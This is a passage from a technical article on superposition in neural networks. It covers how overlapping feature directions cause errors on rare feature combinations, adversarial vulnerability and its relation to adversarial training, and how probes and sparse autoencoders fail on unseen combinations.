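Cutting a multidimensional feature into pieces preserves the premise of one direction per feature but violates the premise that features occur independently. If the pieces do not overlap, exactly one is on whenever the property is active. If they overlap, as the latents for character counts do, neighbouring pieces are often on together. Suppose ten evenly spaced pieces cover a circle, each on for a quarter of it, and the property is active on 1 percent of inputs. Each piece is then on for 0.25 percent of all inputs, but for 60 percent of the inputs on which its neighbour is on. Pieces on opposite sides of the circle are never on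 together.

Overlapping pieces also raise k. With ten overlapping pieces per circle, 50 active circles activate 125 pieces on average, compared with 50 if the pieces didn't overlap. The worst-case width grows with k², so the overlapping pieces need more than six times as many neurons.

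## Rare combinations, adversarial inputs and unfamiliar data

Training rewards a network for being right on typical inputs, so errors on unusual inputs can remain after training. An unusual input may combine features that rarely occur together, be designed by an attacker to make the network fail, or come from a kind of data missing from the training set. In small networks, superposition can cause failures on all three. It is unknown how many of the failures of large networks it explains.

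### Errors that cost almost nothing in training

If there are a million independent on/off features and an average of 30 are active at each token, each feature is on with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵. In a training text of 10¹² tokens, a given pair is on together about 900 times. A given triple is expected to occur only 0.03 times, so about 97 percent of triples never occur.

Suppose the two features of one pair point in opposite directions and cancel whenever both are on. The cancellation adds about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ to the average squared error per token. Dropping one of the features would add 3 × 10⁻⁵, almost 17,000 times as much, so training creates very little pressure to separate the pair.

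The evidence is even more limited for features such as language or topic, because they persist through whole documents. If each document has 1,000 tokens, the expected number of documents containing the pair is 0.9, and the pair has a 41 percent chance of never occurring.

A token with 30 active features nevertheless contains 4,060 triples of features, of which about 3,950 never occurred in training. A network that failed on most unseen triples would fail on every token, and training would correct it. The errors that survive training therefore affect only a small share of the possible combinations. For example, if the network stored all million features as opposite pairs, only about one token in 2,200 would contain both features from the same pair.

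Elhage and colleagues' earlier argument about inputs with a single active feature does not apply here, because only about three tokens in 10¹² have at most one active feature. A particular collision still adds very little to the average loss, because its contribution depends only on how often that combination of features occurs.

### Combinations that no readout can recover

In the earlier example of three features that share two neurons, the directions are 120 degrees apart. With on/off values, there are eight combinations:

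| Features on | Activations |
|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) |

The first and last rows are identical, so no readout can distinguish them. The best policy is to answer "all off", because that case is far more common.

If features can take any strength, many more inputs produce the same activations as each other. For example, strengths of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same result as 0.4, 0 and 0, because adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activations.

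Elhage and colleagues describe the triangle as what remains of three dimensions after removing the direction along which all three features increase together. For rare features of equal importance, removing this direction causes the least error. If a million features with the probabilities above formed such triangles, only one token in 110 million would activate all three features in any of the triangles.

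*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition that rules out collisions. A set of directions is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero, with weights that are not all zero. If the smallest dependent set has more than 2k members, no two different combinations of up to k features produce the same activations, whatever the features' strengths and signs. An opposite pair is a dependent set of two, so it fails this test even at k = 1, and a triangle is a dependent set of three, so it fails from k = 2.

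Random directions easily meet this condition. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, any 10,000 random directions are linearly independent, so the condition holds up to k = 5,000. Exact collisions come from small, regular arrangements of directions, which toy networks learn because the collisions barely increase their loss. When directions are scattered across a wide layer, the more likely failure is that a linear readout gives the wrong answer even though the activations still contain the right one. It is not known which situation is more common in language models.

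### Small changes chosen by an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. An altered photograph of a truck might look unchanged to a person while a classifier labels it a car.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can exploit interference by changing many overlapping features a little, so that their effects on one readout add up.

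The effect can be large. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, a million features and 30 active, the list of feature values has a length of √30, or about 5.5. Suppose an attacker may change the list by a tenth of that length, 0.55. The best attack changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, which shifts the target's readout by

0.55 × √(1 + n/m) ≈ 5.5

A shift of 0.5 is enough to cross the usual threshold. The typical change to any one feature is only about 0.0005. Without superposition, the same attack could shift the readout by at most 0.55.

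This calculation assumes that features can take any small value. If they are strictly on or off, the attacker has to flip about a dozen well-chosen features. Attackers also control pixels or words rather than features, and earlier layers may suppress tiny changes before they reach this layer.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes their toy model more vulnerable to adversarial examples, using perturbations a tenth as long as the average input vector. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per neuron. They were reluctant to draw conclusions about real networks, because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

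Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 neurons and 30 levels of sparsity. The correlation between vulnerability and features per neuron was about 0.99. When they used a more standard attack, which follows the gradient of the error, vulnerability dipped sharply where the features formed opposite pairs. They cannot fully explain the dip, but suggest that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

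Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the arrangement directly. Each of their artificial inputs contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. A linear network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer neurons than classes. If w_i is the direction of class i, the most efficient way to turn the answer from class s into class t is to change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

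w_i · (w_t − w_s)

This changes only the evidence for s and t if the directions are perpendicular and equal in length, but it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes if the directions overlap.

Attacks that followed the gradient matched this formula with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 neurons and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 neurons. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is itself the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The control experiments are better evidence of the cause. When the layer had as many neurons as classes, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

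The same account explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and 5 percent of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33 percent. When the correlations linked all the classes in a cycle, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

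Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. They compared each attack's effect on the unrelated classes with the effect the overlaps predict. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two neurons in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten neurons. One attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

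But Shi and colleagues note that as layers got wider, these classifiers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant, even though the overlaps predicted the attacks much less well. Overlap between classes therefore seems to affect what an attack looks like more than whether it succeeds. Features in earlier layers might still overlap and contribute to the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues themselves conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

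### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks should reduce it. The standard method, adversarial training, adds attacked inputs to the training data. Elhage and colleagues found that it reduced superposition in their toy model, but eliminating it took attacks with a vector length 80 percent of the input's. Gorton and Lewis trained toy models on equal parts of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models stored fewer features per neuron than models trained only on ordinary inputs, and they were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest.

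Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that attacks can easily disrupt, which leaves fewer to store. In the main experiment, 30 of 100 features were strong and 70 were weak. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinarily trained networks kept all 100 features at the two highest.

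The experiment's design made this result hard to avoid. Weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attacks had a length of roughly 0.9 or more, a tenth of the average input's length. The attacks were therefore several times larger than needed to erase or imitate any weak feature. The experiment does show, however, how a lower feature count could be a side effect of robust training rather than the reason it works.

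The features of a real network are unknown, so researchers have to rely on proxies for superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that differed in robustness. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs had lower reconstruction error on the more robust versions. Gorton and Lewis argue that less superposition makes activations easier to reconstruct, and they could think of no other cause for the lower error. Another possible cause is that robust training removes fine detail from the activations, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

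They also found that strong attacks raised the average number of active latents in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. An attack that nudges many features at once would have this effect, but so might any unfamiliar activations that the SAE cannot describe efficiently.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different proxy and got a different answer. They calculated the share p_j of all latent activity that belongs to each latent j, and defined the effective number of features as

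F = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)

If 100 latents are equally active, F is 100. If a few of them account for most of the activity, F is much lower.

Adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value in networks that distinguished two classes, but reduced it by up to 60 percent in those that distinguished ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, F fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deepest ones. F was more likely to rise in wider networks and on easier tasks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while those without it have to discard some. This doesn't explain all their results. With three classes, for example, training against weak attacks raised F, while training against stronger ones lowered it.

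In the deepest layers of ResNet-18, one study's proxy indicates less superposition after robust training, while the other study's proxy indicates more. The two studies used different images, so these results do not strictly contradict each other.

F also depends on more than the number of features. In the earlier example of a million features whose frequencies fall as 0.5/i, F would be about 10,900 if each feature had its own latent and the same strength when on. If the frequencies were equal, F would be a million. Adversarial training could therefore raise F just by making features more equally active. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks and leave open whether superposition causes vulnerability.

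### When the usual combinations change

Non-adversarial inputs can also cause failures if they combine features in new ways. Suppose a network represents "the text is in Welsh" and "the text is computer code" in opposite directions, since the two rarely occurred together in training. If they were independent and each had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵, they would cancel on about one in 67,000 of the tokens where at least one is on. At a company whose programmers write their comments in Welsh, they might cancel on half of such tokens, so a previously negligible error would become common even though the network's weights had not changed.

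Features that usually occur together cause a different problem. In the earlier example of four features that shared one neuron, each active feature added 0.25 to all four readings. If three are on without the fourth, all four readings are 0.75, so a threshold of 1/2 wrongly marks the fourth as on. If only one is on, the threshold misses it. A better readout wouldn't help, because the neuron's value depends only on how many of the four features are on.

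Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that helpful interference matches the signal less well when correlations in new data differ from those in the training data. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a network has to recognise without the words that usually accompany Christmas. In the bag-of-words network described earlier, "Christmas" had a reading of only about 0.2 on its own.

Sometimes the activations contain the answer, but the tool that reads them has learned a shortcut. In the triangle, for example, suppose researchers train a linear probe, a readout fitted to labelled examples, to detect feature 1. Their examples contain only two combinations, features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together. The activations are (0.5, 0.87) and (−1, 0), and a natural choice is to draw the boundary halfway between them.

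That boundary passes exactly through (0.5, −0.87), which represents features 1 and 3 together. The probe therefore classifies all its training examples correctly but cannot classify this new pair. The first neuron alone would give a correct linear readout, since it is 0.5 for both pairs that include feature 1 and −1 for the pair that does not. However, the training examples provide no reason to prefer this readout over the one that fails.

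Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes and SAEs on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features of varying strength. They withheld certain combinations of features from training, then measured how well each method predicted whether a particular feature exceeded 1/2 on inputs with those combinations. They compared both with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse explanation of each input separately.

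When FISTA used the true feature directions, it was about 97 percent accurate on the withheld combinations at every size. When it used directions learned from the data, it reached 92 percent with up to 500 features, compared with 83 percent for linear probes. With many more features, the learned directions were poor and the probes did better. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probes at any size.

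The SAEs did poorly mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. Replacing their encoder with FISTA while keeping those directions made little difference. With 100 features, 10 active and 47 neurons, SAEs trailed the linear probes however much data they had, while the FISTA-based method recovered the features almost perfectly from about 1,000 examples.

Accuracy was high with the true directions, so the activations still contained the information about new combinations. Tools can therefore fail on new combinations even when the representation preserves this information. The experiment does not show that language models preserve it, since a trained network could have merged features that always occurred together.

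The same researchers compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks using activations from Gemma-2-2B. FISTA with learned directions averaged 95.8 percent, linear probes 95.6 and SAEs 94.6. These tasks did not involve new combinations of concepts. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text, so the methods remain untested on such combinations in a language model.

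### What a worst-case guarantee would exclude

If a layer had a worst-case guarantee for linear readouts with up to k active features, it would exclude some of these failures but not others:

| Cause of failure | Excluded? |
|---|---|
| A rare combination of up to k features | Yes |
| Up to k features that no longer occur with their usual companions | Yes |
| An attacker who switches on the most harmful features, with at most k on in total | Yes |
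| An attacker who changes a million features slightly | No, because more than k features are then active |
| A probe or SAE that learned the wrong directions | No, because the guarantee covers only one particular set of readouts |
| An earlier layer that computes a feature wrongly | No, because the guarantee takes the features' values as given |

No one has shown that a trained language model has such a guarantee, and ordinary training does not aim for one. Gorton and Lewis suggest thinking of ordinary training as reducing the average interference and adversarial training as reducing the maximum. But adversarial training uses only the attacks that researchers generate, so it cannot guarantee safety against others. In the earlier experiments by Borobia and colleagues, even toy networks trained to minimise average squared error could not reliably detect every feature when just two were active.

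Real layers may also be too narrow for the worst-case guarantee. For a million features with 30 active, the earlier worst-case formula gives a sufficient width of about 199,000 neurons, while the Gemma-2-2B layer has 2,304. The layer could still have a guarantee, because a smaller width might also be enough.

If researchers knew the true directions of a network's on/off features, they could check linear readouts directly. A readout's worst inputs activate the features that overlap with it most, so researchers could find them just by sorting the features by overlap. Applying this check to an SAE would test its latents, which may not match the model's features. Checking whether any readout at all could tell every sparse combination apart is much harder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that finding the smallest set of linearly dependent directions is usually intractable.

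In the linear networks of Stevinson and colleagues, if the class directions are perpendicular and equally long, the network's scores are proportional to the evidence for each class. No attack can then change the network's answer without changing the correct one. But perpendicular directions require at least as many neurons as classes, which rules out superposition.
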